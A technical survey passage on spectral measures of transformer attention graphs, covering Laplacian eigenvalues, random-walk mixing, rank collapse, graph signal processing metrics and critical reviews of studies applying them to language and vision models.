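Transposing A reverses every angle, which turns the magnetic Laplacian L(q) into its complex conjugate. The eigenvalues stay the same, so they also can't be used to tell A from its transpose. Angles affect the eigenvalues only if the edges form a loop. The broadcasting and collecting heads have no loops, so their L(q) has the same eigenvalues as D − W for any q.

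The eigenvectors of the magnetic Laplacian do encode direction. *Transformers Meet Directed Graphs* shows that each directed edge tends to produce a difference in angle between its two ends in the first eigenvector. The three outer tokens have a positive angle relative to the hub in the broadcasting head and a negative one in the collecting head. A measure of attention direction based on this Laplacian would therefore have to use its eigenvectors.

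So far, researchers have mainly used these matrices to describe directed graphs given to a transformer as input. *Transformers Meet Directed Graphs* uses their eigenvectors as position information, and *DTA-GT* does the same for graphs of neural network architectures. *Generating Directed Graphs with Dual Attention and Asymmetric Encoding* also considers stacking the results for several values of q.

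Noël tried two directed variants on attention graphs as a check on the study of active and passive sentences. The first averages I − A with its transpose to obtain real eigenvalues, which gives I − W, a matrix no more directed than the default.

The second variant is a magnetic Laplacian with a fixed angle of 0.2 radians for each direction. Noël reports that, for both variants, the changes in λ2 have the same sign as with the default, first peak in the same early layer, and stay within 15% in size. This agreement is weak evidence that direction doesn't matter, because such a small angle would have little effect on λ2 if it is well separated from the other eigenvalues. The eigenvalues are the same for angles of 0.2 and −0.2, so the effect has no first-order term and starts with the square of the angle, which is 0.04.

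## From connectivity in one layer to mixing across layers

λ2 describes one layer's graph, but mixing takes place over many layers. The usual link between the two is the random walk. Picture a walker who stands on token i, steps to token j with probability A_ij, and then steps again by the same rule. Weight each token's starting value by the probability that the walker is there after t steps. The result is the value that token i would have after t rounds of averaging with A. If the walker's position soon stops depending on the starting token, repeated attention soon makes the tokens alike.

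### The classical bound

A random walk is reversible if there is a distribution π, positive on every token, such that π_i A_ij = π_j A_ji for every pair. In the long run, the walker then crosses each edge equally often in both directions and spends a share π_i of the time on token i. If every token can reach every other, the walker's distribution comes within δ of π, from any starting token, after at most

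ln(1 / (π_min δ)) / (1 − μ2)

steps. Here π_min is the smallest entry of π, and μ2 is the second-largest eigenvalue of A in absolute value. The difference 1 − μ2 is the spectral gap. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, apply this bound to attention but warn that it is only an analogy. Attention matrices are generally not reversible, and they change with the input, the layer and the head.

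The bound works well for the two-block pattern. With ten tokens and 5% of attention crossing between the blocks, μ2 is 0.9. For δ = 0.01, the bound gives 69 steps, while the walker needs 38. In this symmetric pattern, 1 − μ2 equals λ2, so a low λ2 means slow mixing.

For other attention matrices, the λ2 of the normalised Laplacian is still a spectral gap, but of a random walk on the symmetrised graph. This walk can cross every edge in either direction, including from a token to later tokens that attend to it.

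### What the causal mask does to the walk

Under a causal mask, the walker always ends up at the first token, so applying one head's matrix repeatedly makes every token's value converge to the first token's. In the masked version of the "the cat sat" example, "the", "cat" and "sat" start at 0, 4 and 8. After ten rounds, "cat" and "sat" are both at about 0.1. Without the mask, the same scores would bring all three tokens to their average, 4.

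The stationary distribution puts all its probability on the first token, so π_min is 0 and the classical bound is infinite. The walk isn't reversible either, since a token cannot attend to a later token that attends to it.

The eigenvalues of a causal attention matrix are its diagonal entries, so μ2 is the largest share of attention that any token after the first gives to itself, regardless of where the rest of its attention goes. The table compares μ2 and the λ2 of D − W with the walker's travel time in texts of 1,000 tokens.

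| Each token attends to | Average steps from last token to first | 1/(1 − μ2) | 1/λ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous token | 999 | 1 | 200,000 |
| Itself and the previous token, half each | 1,998 | 2 | 400,000 |
| Itself and all earlier tokens evenly | 8.5 | 2 | 2 |
| The first and the previous token, half each | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| The first token | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The previous-token head takes 999 steps to mix completely, even though all its eigenvalues beyond the first are 0. In a symmetric matrix, those eigenvalues would mean complete mixing in one step. Eigenvalues give the rate at which differences eventually shrink, but in a matrix this far from symmetric, that rate can take a very long time to apply.

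λ2 errs in the other direction. On the symmetrised chain, the walker wanders back and forth and needs on the order of N² steps to cross N tokens, but real attention moves steadily towards the start. λ2 does at least separate the two slow heads from the three fast ones. In the two-sided graph of queries and keys, 1 − σ2 is 0 for the previous-token head, which would suggest that the head never mixes at all.

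### Different layers and different heads

Each layer of a trained language model computes its own attention weights, so the total effect of attention, leaving aside values and residual connections, is a product of different matrices rather than a power of one matrix. The λ2 values of the individual layers don't determine how well that product mixes.

Suppose four tokens attend without a mask. In the first layer, tokens 1 and 2 average their values, as do tokens 3 and 4. In the second layer, token 1 averages with 3, and token 2 with 4. Each layer's graph consists of two separate pairs, so λ2 is 0 in both. Yet after the second layer, every token holds the average of the four starting values. The same scheme mixes 1,024 tokens completely in ten layers, with λ2 at 0 in each. With a causal mask, the last token can still receive an equal share from every token in this way.

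Heads within a layer can complement each other too. *Beyond Parallelism* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2025) models each head as a walk in the direction information travels, from earlier tokens to later ones, so the walker ends up at the last token. This is the reverse of following the rows of A, and it suits language models because the model predicts the next token from the last position.

Suppose head h moves the walker forward with probability at least p_h at every step. A weighted average of the heads moves it forward with probability at least p, the same weighted average of the p_h. The walker needs at most N − 1 forward moves. In 2(N − 1)/p steps, the expected number of forward moves is at least 2(N − 1), and by a standard tail bound, the walker is unlikely to make fewer than N − 1. The mixing time is therefore at most about 2(N − 1)/p. For 100 tokens and p = 0.5, this is 396 steps. The bound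 is loose for heads with long-range attention, because each forward move is counted as a single position.

The combined walk can mix faster than the fastest head. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde concludes that it cannot, because p cannot exceed the largest p_h, but that doesn't follow from an upper bound. Suppose one head moves the walker from token 1 to token 2 with probability 1 and from token 2 to token 3 with probability 0.01, and a second head has these probabilities swapped. Each head alone takes 101 steps on average to get from token 1 to token 3, but an equal mixture takes about four.

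The experiments used small four-layer transformers with the same number of parameters but 1 to 16 heads. The models learned to copy sequences of 100 random tokens or to shift them by one position. In the second layer of the copying models, simulated walks took 78 steps on average with one head and 3.7 with four. More heads did not always help. In the last layer of the shifting models, the averages were 43 steps with one head and 42 with sixteen. The simulations stopped every walk after 100 steps, so they understate the slowest cases.

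A random walk models attention imperfectly, because a walker leaves each token when it moves to the next, whereas attention copies content and leaves the original in place. A second measure in the paper, fidelity, is closer to what attention does. For each token, it finds the largest share of the token's content that ever reaches the last position, and fidelity is the smallest of these shares. In the eight-head shifting model, the combined heads had higher fidelity than the best single head in the first three layers, for example 0.72% compared with 0.49% in the second. In the 16-head copying model, the combined heads' fidelity was lower than the best single head's in two of the four layers.

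### Slow mixing as a sign of structure

Image models usually have no causal mask, so the walker can keep returning to every token, and μ2 does reflect how the tokens are connected. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, treat slow mixing as useful. If the patches that show a cat mostly attend to each other, a walker that enters the cat stays there for a long time. Such groups are called metastable states, and they raise μ2. In one head of the vision model DINOv1, μ2 was 0.44 for a real image and 0.16 for random pixels.

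This suggests that heads with a high μ2 carry the most information, so Erel and colleagues weight each head by its μ2 instead of averaging all heads equally. In a symmetric matrix whose other eigenvalues are positive, a high μ2 means a low λ2. Their hypothesis is therefore nearly the opposite of the view in *Geometry of Reason*, which treats a high λ2 as a sign of efficient information flow.

They tested the method on a benchmark of 4,276 images. The task was to separate a named object from its background without any training for that task. They took the attention from FLUX, an image generator whose tokens include both words and image patches. Starting from the word for the object, they followed attention backwards for two steps, to the patches that attend to the word directly or through one other token. The table compares this method with ConceptAttention, the previous best, using mIoU,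 which measures overlap with the true regions, and mAP, which measures how well the scores rank object pixels above background pixels.

| Method | Accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | 83.07 | 71.04 | 90.45 |
| Two steps, heads weighted by μ2 | 84.12 | 70.20 | 94.29 |
| Two steps, plain average of heads | 84.00 | 70.02 | 94.28 |
| Three steps, heads weighted by μ2 | 79.25 | 63.32 | 89.80 |

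The two-step method performs best on two of the three measures, but the μ2 weighting adds only 0.12 points of accuracy. In a test where a simple classifier had to name the object from attention maps, the weighting raised accuracy from 71.6% to 72.4% for DINOv2 and made practically no difference for DINOv1 and CLIP. These results are only weak evidence that μ2 identifies the informative heads.

Two steps of the walk fill in the object. Erel and colleagues explain that the drop after a third step occurs because the walk drifts towards hub tokens, which mostly show background, making the object less distinct again.

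The weighting would not carry over to causal language models, because it would favour any head in which even one token after the first attends mostly to itself.

### When mixing makes tokens alike

A language model has to predict a different next token at almost every position, so its hidden states can't all converge. The extreme case of convergence is rank collapse, in which every token has the same hidden state and the matrix of hidden states has rank one. In 2021, Dong and colleagues proved that networks made only of attention layers approach this state extremely fast as depth grows. Their proof assumed that every token can attend to every other.

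Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, extended the result to causal and local masks. It is enough that one token exists to which all others can attend, directly or through intermediate tokens. Let r be the largest number of steps that any token needs to reach this central token, and let m be the smallest attention weight that ever occurs between permitted pairs. If the value matrices don't make the hidden states grow without limit, then after t layers the spread of the tokens around their mean is at most

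C × (1 − m^r)^(t/r)

for some constant C. Under a full causal mask, every token attends to the first directly, so r is 1. If each token may attend only to itself and the previous token, r is N − 1 and the bound shrinks far more slowly.

The formula gives a bound that is much too loose to predict how fast tokens actually converge. For ten tokens that split their attention evenly between themselves and the previous token, the bound halves only once every 3,200 layers or so, whereas the walker gets from the last token to the first in 18 steps on average. Comparing the upper bounds for two masks also can't show which mask leads to faster collapse, so experiments are better evidence for that. Wu and colleagues passed 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens through a version of BERT, an encoder model, stripped down to its attention layers. The tokens converged under all four masks tested, and more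 slowly under the local ones.

### What prevents the collapse

The unmasked "the cat sat" example shows how the rest of the network can counteract the averaging. One attention step keeps the shared part of the values and multiplies the contrast between tokens by μ2 = 1/4. If the head multiplies its averages by a number v, a one-dimensional stand-in for the value and output matrices, and adds them to the existing values, then

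- the shared part grows by a factor of 1 + v
- the contrast grows by a factor of 1 + v/4

With v = 1, each layer reduces the contrast to 5/8 of its former size relative to the shared part, as calculated earlier. After 12 layers, the contrast is at 0.4% of its original relative size, compared with 0.000006% under pure averaging. The residual connection therefore greatly slows the collapse but doesn't stop it.

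With v = −1/2, the shared part shrinks to 1/2 of its size and the contrast to 7/8, so the tokens become relatively more different. The values 0, 4 and 8 become −1.5, 2 and 5.5. The attention matrix, μ2 and λ2 are the same in both cases.

Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's hidden state to a standard size, can also affect whether collapse happens, although Dong and colleagues had suggested that it plays no role in preventing it. Wu and colleagues proved that collapse can still happen with normalisation if the value matrices only rotate or reflect the hidden states. But they also found value matrices for which it does not happen, and their simplest example has just two tokens.

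The first token attends to itself, and the second splits its attention evenly between the two. The value matrix turns a hidden state (a, b) into (a, wa + b), where w > 1. If w = 2 and the tokens start at (0, 1) and (−0.5, −0.87), averaging moves the second token to (−0.25, 0.07), the value matrix moves it to (−0.25, −0.43), and rescaling to length 1 returns it to (−0.5, −0.87). The tokens can therefore stay apart however many layers are applied. Without the rescaling, the second token would drift to (0, 1) and join the first.

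Wu and colleagues measured trained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models with all their components intact. The hidden states kept full rank through all layers, although the tokens gradually moved into a narrow range of directions. No measure computed from the attention matrix alone can show whether a model's tokens are collapsing, because that also depends on the value matrices, the residual connection and the normalisation.

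### Heads built on the Laplacian

*Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* replaces A with I − A in some or all heads, which gives the model direct control over the differences between tokens. Such a head's output for a token is the token's own value minus the average of the values it attends to. The change adds no parameters. In the one-dimensional example, the head leaves the shared part unchanged and multiplies the contrast by 1 + v(1 − μ2). The values 0, 4 and 8 become 3, 4 and 5 when v = −1, the same as under pure averaging, and −3, 4 and 11 when v = 1.

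A token that attends only to itself receives no update from a Laplacian head. Such a head can therefore leave tokens unchanged without using an attention sink. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so the head never changes it.

The modification improved results in all three settings tested:

| Model and task | Standard heads | Best with Laplacian heads |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, ImageNet accuracy | 81.45% | 82.73% (3 of 12 heads) |
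| Self-supervised image model, ImageNet accuracy | 72.08% | 73.34% (3 of 6 heads) |
| Language model, 135 million parameters, bits per byte | 0.8775 | 0.8741 (all heads) |
| Language model, 1.45 billion parameters, bits per byte | 0.6850 | 0.6790 (all heads) |

Bits per byte measures prediction error, so lower is better. The language-model gains were below 1%, but they appeared at all three sizes tested and grew with size.

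The tokens became smoother with the new heads, even though the models could have used these heads to keep tokens apart. In the image classifiers, tokens from the same image grew more similar with depth than they did in the standard model. In the language models, fewer independent directions accounted for 99% of the variance in a text's hidden states, while tokens with the same next word became easier to tell from the rest. The paper concludes that smoothing can be beneficial. This makes sense for image classification, where all patches of an image share one label.

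It is less clear that the smoothing causes the gains. A Laplacian head is equivalent to an ordinary head with its sign reversed plus a linear map of each token's own hidden state. This linear map does not mix tokens, and it could account for part of the improvement.

### Token clusters in trained models

Tokens might also form clusters, a state between full mixing and no mixing. Geshkovski and colleagues studied this mathematically in a simplified transformer whose query, key and value matrices are all the identity. There, the tokens always end up at a single point. When attention is sharply focused, they are expected to form clusters quickly, and the clusters to merge slowly. *Part 1* (2026), the first post in a LessWrong series, looks for this behaviour in BERT, four sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of ALBERT.

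One of its measures is the share of token pairs whose hidden states have a cosine similarity above 0.9. Another is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions the hidden states use. ALBERT is a good test case because it applies the same layer repeatedly, so it can run for more steps than usual. On a Wikipedia paragraph, the base version collapsed almost completely, with nearly all pairs above 0.9 and an effective rank of about 1.4. In the xlarge version, the share of pairs above 0.9 stayed below 30% and the effective rank stayed above 55, even after 48 steps.

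GPT-2 small reached 87–97% of pairs on long prompts, which is compatible with the full rank that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2. If all hidden states share one large component, their cosine similarities are high and their effective rank is low, even though the smaller components still distinguish the tokens.

The idealised theory also predicts that an energy, which increases as the tokens point in more similar directions, rises at every layer. In *Part 1*, this energy fell at some layer for every model and prompt. Some layers therefore push tokens apart, as the head with v = −1/2 does in the example. *Part 1* suggests that the value matrices may be the cause but leaves the test for a later part.

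The post tracks λ2 by layer to see whether attention follows the clusters. It first balances each head's matrix by alternately dividing the rows and columns by their sums until every row and column sums to 1. It then symmetrises the result, computes λ2 from the normalised Laplacian and averages over heads. According to the post, layers with many clusters should have a low λ2, but it doesn't yet report the correlation.

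The post withholds its λ2 results for GPT-2 because the causal mask alone might produce low values. In fact, balancing drives λ2 to 0 for every causal head, whatever the text, because the only causal matrix whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is the identity, in which every token attends only to itself. With two tokens and an initial weight of 1/2 from the second to the first, that weight falls to 1/3 after one round of balancing, 1/5 after two and 1/201 after a hundred. The λ2 of a GPT-2 head would mostly depend on when the software stopped balancing. The post's planned correction is to subtract the λ2 of a head with even causal attention, but that value also goes to 0.

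Balancing works for BERT and ALBERT, which have no causal mask, and it removes the effect of attention sinks. But if every token spreads its attention in the same way, for example with 90% on a sink, balancing turns the matrix into even attention with a λ2 of 1.

Collapse can also raise λ2. Tokens with identical hidden states have identical keys, so without a mask attention spreads evenly over them and λ2 is 1. *Part 1* therefore leaves out layers with an effective rank below 10 when it classifies heads by their λ2. In those layers, a high λ2 results from the tokens already being alike, and further averaging would change almost nothing.

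## Hidden states as signals on the attention graph

λ2 depends only on the attention weights, so it can't distinguish a head that connects tokens with nearly identical hidden states from one that connects very different tokens. Graph signal processing, which extends Fourier analysis from time series to networks, offers measures that use both the graph and the hidden states. It treats each hidden-state dimension as a signal, which is a number at every token, and measures how much the signal varies between tokens that attend to each other.

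### The graph Fourier transform

To illustrate these measures, suppose a transformer with no causal mask processes the phrase "red car blue van". The symmetrised attention weight is 0.4 between "red" and "car", 0.3 between "blue" and "van", and 0.05 on each of the four edges between the two pairs. Each hidden state is a single number, 9 for "red", 3 for "car", 3 for "blue" and 1 for "van".

The graph Fourier transform describes these numbers as a mixture of the Laplacian's eigenvectors, which this field calls modes. If the columns of U are the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, and the rows of X are the hidden states, the transform is

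X̂ = UᵀX

The energy e_m of mode m is the sum of the squared entries in row m of X̂. For the mode that contrasts the two pairs, the coefficient is (9 + 3 − 3 − 1)/2 = 4, so the energy is 16.

| Mode | What it contrasts | Eigenvalue of D − W | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing, all tokens are equal | 0 | 64 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | The two pairs | 0.2 | 16 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | "blue" and "van" | 0.7 | 2 |
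| (1, −1, 0, 0) | "red" and "car" | 0.9 | 18 |

The energies add up to 100, as do the squared hidden states. A mode's eigenvalue plays the role of frequency, since modes with higher eigenvalues change more across heavy edges.

### Dirichlet energy and smoothness

Dirichlet energy adds up the squared differences between tokens, each multiplied by its edge weight:

E = Σ_{i<j} W_ij ‖X_i − X_j‖² = Σ_m λ_m e_m

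In the example, E = 0.2 × 16 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.9 × 18 = 20.8. If "car" and "van" swap hidden states, λ2 stays at 0.2 but E rises to 29.6, because "red" and "car", which are joined by the heaviest edge, now differ by 8.

Dirichlet energy also grows with the square of the hidden states' norm, which makes raw values hard to compare between layers. In the framework for detecting hallucinations, Noël found an "energy mountain" in three GPT-2 family models processing factual statements. The energy started at about 10,000, peaked at 2 to 9 million in the middle layers and fell to about 100,000 at the output. Noël interprets the decline as convergence, but a single token could produce most of this curve. Trained models often give the first token an exceptionally large hidden state in their middle layers. A hidden state with a norm of 3,000 and a total edge weight of 0.5 to tokens with much smaller states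 would add about 4.5 million to the energy.

Dividing by the total squared size removes this dependence on scale. Noël calls E/‖X‖² the smoothness index, although higher values mean rougher signals. It is 0.21 in the example. *Geometry of Reason* instead defines smoothness as

1 − E / (λ_N ‖X‖²)

where λ_N is the largest eigenvalue. This gives 0.77 in the example, and higher values do mean smoother signals. The formula can't go below 0, because E is at most λ_N‖X‖², yet the paper reports negative smoothness for many invalid proofs, so its code must compute something else. *Spectral Archaeology* describes its smoothness as energy divided by signal magnitude, like Noël's index, but labels the models with high values "smooth".

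### HFER and spectral entropy

The high-frequency energy ratio, HFER, is the share of energy in the modes above a cutoff K, usually half the number of tokens:

HFER = (e_{K+1} + … + e_N) / (e_1 + … + e_N)

In the example, the upper two modes hold 20 of the 100 units, so HFER is 0.20. Swapping "car" and "van" raises it to 0.32.

Spectral entropy measures how evenly the energy is spread over the modes. With p_m for the share of mode m,

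SE = −Σ p_m ln p_m

The shares 0.64, 0.16, 0.02 and 0.18 give an entropy of 0.97. Its exponential is 2.6, so the energy is spread as widely as if it were split equally among 2.6 modes. *Spectral Archaeology* uses the same name for the entropy of the Laplacian's eigenvalues, which doesn't involve the hidden states.

Both HFER and spectral entropy include the constant mode, so they also depend on what all tokens have in common. Adding 4 to every hidden state in the example lowers HFER from 0.20 to 0.07, even though the differences between tokens do not change and E stays at 20.8. The hidden states of trained models often share a large component, and HFER can fall from one layer to the next only because this component grows.

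Attention sinks also affect HFER and the entropy. In a layer with a strong sink, many eigenvalues of D − W nearly coincide, as they do in the star graph, so small changes in the remaining attention can move energy across the cutoff. The mode that contrasts the sink with all other tokens has the largest eigenvalue and always counts as high-frequency. If the sink's hidden state is far larger than the rest, nearly all the energy falls into this mode. With 100 tokens, HFER is then about 0.99 and the entropy about 0.06.

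HFER and entropy can carry almost the same information. *Geometry of Reason* reports a correlation of −0.975 between them on mathematical proofs at layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B. Dirichlet energy also follows HFER closely, with a correlation of 0.89, while λ2 is only weakly correlated with HFER (−0.29) and entropy (0.29). Because three of the four measures overlap this much, agreement among all four is much weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

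Part of the −0.975 correlation between HFER and entropy probably comes from pooling valid and invalid proofs. If the two groups differed by three standard deviations on both measures, pooling alone would produce a correlation of about 0.7 in magnitude. A sink whose share of the energy varies from text to text would also push HFER and entropy in opposite directions. The two measures are not near-duplicates everywhere, since at layer 8 of the same model HFER separates valid from invalid proofs with a Cohen's d of 2.39, while entropy barely separates them (d = 0.08).

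### The Poincaré inequality

The Poincaré inequality links λ2 to the hidden states. Subtract the average hidden state from every token, so that each dimension sums to zero. The constant mode then has no energy, and every other mode has an eigenvalue of at least λ2:

E = Σ_{m≥2} λ_m e_m ≥ λ2 Σ_{m≥2} e_m = λ2 ‖X‖²

Dividing by λ2 gives

‖X‖² ≤ E / λ2

For centred hidden states, ‖X‖² is their total variance multiplied by the number of tokens. In the example, the centred values are 5, −1, −1 and −3, so ‖X‖² is 36. The bound is 20.8/0.2 = 104. It would be exact if the hidden states varied only along the Fiedler vector.

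If λ2 is high and the Dirichlet energy is low, the tokens must be similar. A high λ2 alone does not guarantee this, because the energy may be high too. The proof uses the unnormalised Laplacian, D − W. Many published λ2 values probably come from a normalised Laplacian, for which the tokens have to be centred on their degree-weighted mean.

Noël uses the inequality to argue that connectivity makes a model robust. Suppose a matrix W_out turns hidden states into outputs, and a centred perturbation δ changes the hidden states. Then

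‖change in output‖ ≤ ‖W_out‖ × √(E(δ)/λ2)

This is correct, but it doesn't show that a high λ2 protects the output. The output changes by at most ‖W_out‖ × ‖δ‖ for any graph, and the Poincaré inequality only replaces ‖δ‖ with something at least as large. Doubling every edge weight doubles both λ2 and E(δ), so the bound stays the same.

The centring condition also excludes perturbations that push every token in the same direction. These have zero Dirichlet energy but can still change the output a lot. And the result covers only a linear readout of one layer, not the later layers, where attention would spread the perturbation between tokens.

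### Active and passive sentences in 20 languages

Most published studies use these measures to try to detect errors, for example in proofs and tool calls, but three mainly describe how models process text. In the earliest, Noël expected attention to rearrange when a sentence changes from active to passive, because the agent and the object of the action swap places. Noël tested Phi-3-Mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 1B in 20 languages, subtracting the active λ2 from the passive λ2 and averaging the difference over layers 2 to 5, a window chosen in advance after pilot runs. The main text reports at least ten paraphrases per voice and language, but an appendix reports three. A follow-up used 50 in six languages.

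The largest change was in Phi-3-Mini, where λ2 fell by 0.446 for English, and by 0.444 in the follow-up. It fell by 0.134 for French and changed by no more than about 0.02 for the other 18 languages. Changes in the other two models were small. For Qwen, even the direction is unclear, because the text describes negative shifts for every type of language but a robustness table gives an average of +0.019. The same table gives an average of −0.112 for Phi-3-Mini, but based on the figures for the 20 languages, the average can't be lower than about −0.05.

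Sentence length is unlikely to explain the English result. Noël matched the two versions in length where feasible and reports that controls for length, tense and number did not reproduce the result. The other two models also showed no comparable drop on English passives, so the extra words alone can't explain it.

Tokenisation is harder to assess. Noël correlated the size of the λ2 change with the number of tokens per character and found r = 0.51 for Qwen, −0.44 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.29 for Llama. Noël interprets the opposite signs as different strategies for handling fragmented words. However, the rank correlations, which limit the influence of outliers, are −0.11, 0.18 and −0.25. For each model, the sign is the reverse of the original correlation's, so a few extreme languages probably produce the original results. For Phi-3-Mini, English is an obvious candidate because it has the largest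 effect and few tokens per character.

English may also dominate the study's most striking correlation. Across the 20 languages, the change in Phi-3-Mini's λ2 correlates at −0.976 with how much worse the model predicts passive sentences than active ones. With 18 of the 20 points near zero on one axis, a correlation this strong mostly reflects that English is extreme on both measures. *Spectral Archaeology* cites the correlation as separate support, but its three coefficients and confidence intervals are identical to those in the earlier study. Only the number of languages and one of the models differ, so the result can't be a replication.

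Noël also switched off groups of early attention heads to test for a causal link. In Phi-3-Mini, this changed λ2 in layers 2 to 5 by at most 0.012, far less than the 0.446 drop. Either the heads responsible for the English effect are elsewhere, or other heads compensate for the ones switched off.

A smaller experiment in the same paper compared four prompting methods on 95 logic tasks with Phi-3.5-mini. Step-by-step prompting was the most accurate, at 69.5%, and had an above-average λ2. The two methods with below-average λ2 were right only 25–27% of the time. Noël takes this as a sign that successful reasoning maintains connectivity. But in *Spectral Archaeology*'s single-sentence example, step-by-step prompting had the lowest λ2. Four methods are too few to establish a trend, and their prompts probably also differed in length.

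### Connectivity across versions of Phi

*Spectral Archaeology* extends the comparison to more models and ten languages. It aims to show that attention graphs carry traces of how a model was trained. Its main evidence comes from Microsoft's Phi series:

| Model | Release | English λ2, active | Change in the passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 0.25 | about 0 |
| Phi-2 | December 2023 | 0.20–0.30 | about 0 |
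| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 0.90 | −0.76 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | August 2024 | 0.88 | −0.74 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 0.30 | +0.01 |

The paper concludes that the change between code-focused and chat-focused training caused damage that produced the drop, and that Microsoft had repaired this damage by Phi-4. The pattern is compatible with this explanation, but the drop appears only once and disappears only once. The models also range from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters and use different tokenisers. The paper acknowledges that only training identical models on different data could settle the cause. Another of its tables lists Phi-2's English λ2 as 0.94 instead of 0.20–0.30, which would place Phi-2 among the highly connected models.

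The size of the drop varies a good deal with the sentences used. The layer-2 figure for Phi-3-mini is −0.76 in the main experiment, but in the robustness tests it is −0.18 for standard passives, −0.13 for passives with added adjectives and −0.24 for passives with a relative clause. The drop therefore also occurs in longer sentences, but it can be much smaller with a different set of short ones.

The paper's main active and passive sentences may not be well matched. The paper says they have the same content, but its sample pair is "The author translated the account" and "The account had been evaluated by the electrician". These differ in verb, tense and participants, and the passive is three words longer. The main text reports 200 pairs per language, but an appendix reports 20.

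A change in the attention sink could contribute to the drop in λ2, but a sink alone doesn't explain the high value for active sentences. If the λ2 values come from a normalised Laplacian and attention outside the sink is local, a fall from 0.90 to 0.14 means that the first token's share of attention falls from about 95% to 25%. But with 95% of attention on one token, attention entropy in a ten-token sentence could not exceed about 0.3, and the paper reports 1.134 for active sentences. The paper doesn't report attention to the first token or recalculate λ2 without that token.

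Switching off all of layer 2 lowered the active λ2 to the passive level. The paper also used gradients to find the heads with the most influence on λ2. Switching off the top ten lowered λ2 to 0.15, compared with 0.20 for ten random heads. A larger effect is expected, since the top ten were chosen for their influence on λ2. Switching off ten random heads produced most of the drop, so it is doubtful that a small specialised circuit maintains the high value.

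The clearest evidence about tokenisation comes from the paper's test of Phi-4 on 30 Japanese sentences in ordinary script, in Latin letters and in English translation. λ2 was 0.78 in Japanese script and 0.25 in the other two. The meaning was the same in all three, so differences in λ2 between languages can come from how a text is written.

*Spectral Archaeology* attributes the effect to tokenisation density, meaning how few tokens express the same content. Length could also contribute. In a purely local head, λ2 falls with the square of the length, so a text 77% longer would account for the entire difference. But the romanised Japanese probably has more tokens than the English and still has the same λ2, which counts against either length or density as the sole explanation. Latin script and familiarity with the spelling are other possible explanations. Final punctuation can also matter, since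 romanised sentences without it had a much higher λ2 in pilot runs.

The paper also sorts models into families by their smoothness at layer 2. Its two thresholds place all nine models in the right group: below 0.5 for Phi-3, 0.5 to 1 for Qwen, and 1 or above for Llama and Mistral. Four further checkpoints also fit. With so few families, this shows that the models differ but not that training data is the reason. Google's Gemma 2, for example, scored 0.91, and the paper counts its placement in the Qwen group as correct despite having no independent way to determine where Gemma belonged.

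### Number sequences of increasing complexity

Bao and colleagues controlled tokenisation and length much more tightly. They gave Llama 3.2 3B sequences of three-digit numbers separated by commas, in which every number and every comma is one token, so a sequence of 1,000 numbers always has 2,000 tokens. The ten types of sequence were a constant, six repeating patterns with periods from 2 to 64, and three chaotic series. They measured 20 examples of each type at 20 lengths.

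On long inputs, the chaotic sequences had the lowest λ2 and the highest HFER and spectral entropy. Among the repeating sequences, HFER and entropy increased with the length of the period, approaching the values for the chaotic sequences. HFER and entropy rise together here but move in opposite directions on proofs in Llama 3.1 8B, so the relationship between them depends on the texts and the layer.

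For sequences with period 64, λ2 initially falls as it does for the chaotic sequences, then starts to rise at about 400 tokens, or roughly three full periods. In the final-layer graph, a tight cluster covers about the first 128 tokens, the length of one period of numbers and commas. A simple explanation is that heads attend to earlier occurrences of the pattern as soon as there are any, which would add long-range links and raise λ2. Chaotic sequences contain few repeats, so the measures may track repetition more directly than complexity.

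A shuffling test supports this. When Bao and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each sequence, keeping the same tokens in the same quantities, the differences between the types shrank substantially. Predictable order can therefore explain most of the result, while token identity and frequency can't. Leaving the commas out of the graph preserved the general trends but separated the types less.

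The evidence on sinks is less complete. Bao and colleagues exclude the opening marker, which keeps it from dominating λ2, but rescaling the rows afterwards inflates the remaining attention. If 90% of a head's attention goes to the marker, rescaling multiplies all its other weights by ten, and the head then counts as much as one that never attended to the marker. The first number could also act as a new sink, and the study doesn't test leaving it out.

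The graph adds some detail, but the broad findings don't require it. Bao and colleagues compared λ2 with a measure of how concentrated each token's attention is, and compared HFER and entropy with versions that analyse hidden states by position in the text and ignore attention. These simpler measures showed the same broad trends with less separation between types. One clear difference was in the sequence with period 2, which looks very rough by position, because neighbouring numbers alternate, but smooth on the attention graph.

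The trends also appeared in Phi-4, SmolLM3 and other Llama models, though less distinctly in the 1-billion-parameter Llama and in the instruction-tuned models. In an early test of whether these trends matter for predictions, Bao and colleagues skipped one layer at a time with 2,000-token inputs and measured the increase in prediction error. Apart from the first two layers, skipping layers 14 and 15 hurt predictions of chaotic sequences the most, and HFER for those sequences has a local peak at layer 15. However, skipping later layers with similarly broad spectra did less harm, and skipping a layer removes everything it does. A more direct test, which they suggest for future work, would remove only the high-frequency modes from the hidden states.

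## Laplacian eigenvalues as hallucination detectors, and what text length explains

Binkowski and colleagues developed LapEigvals from the idea that hallucinations come with a bottleneck in the attention graph. The method uses the largest eigenvalues of each head's matrix, which are its largest diagonal entries. It does not use λ2 or conductance, which are the usual measures of a bottleneck, so how well it detects hallucinations does not show whether bottlenecks cause them.

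### LapEigvals

Binkowski and colleagues first checked whether the eigenvalues differ between true and false answers. For each head, they ran a rank test on the ten largest eigenvalues and another on AttentionScore, LLM-Check's measure of self-attention. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the eigenvalues differed significantly in 91% of heads and AttentionScore in 80%. On the CoQA dataset, the figures were 87% and 40%.

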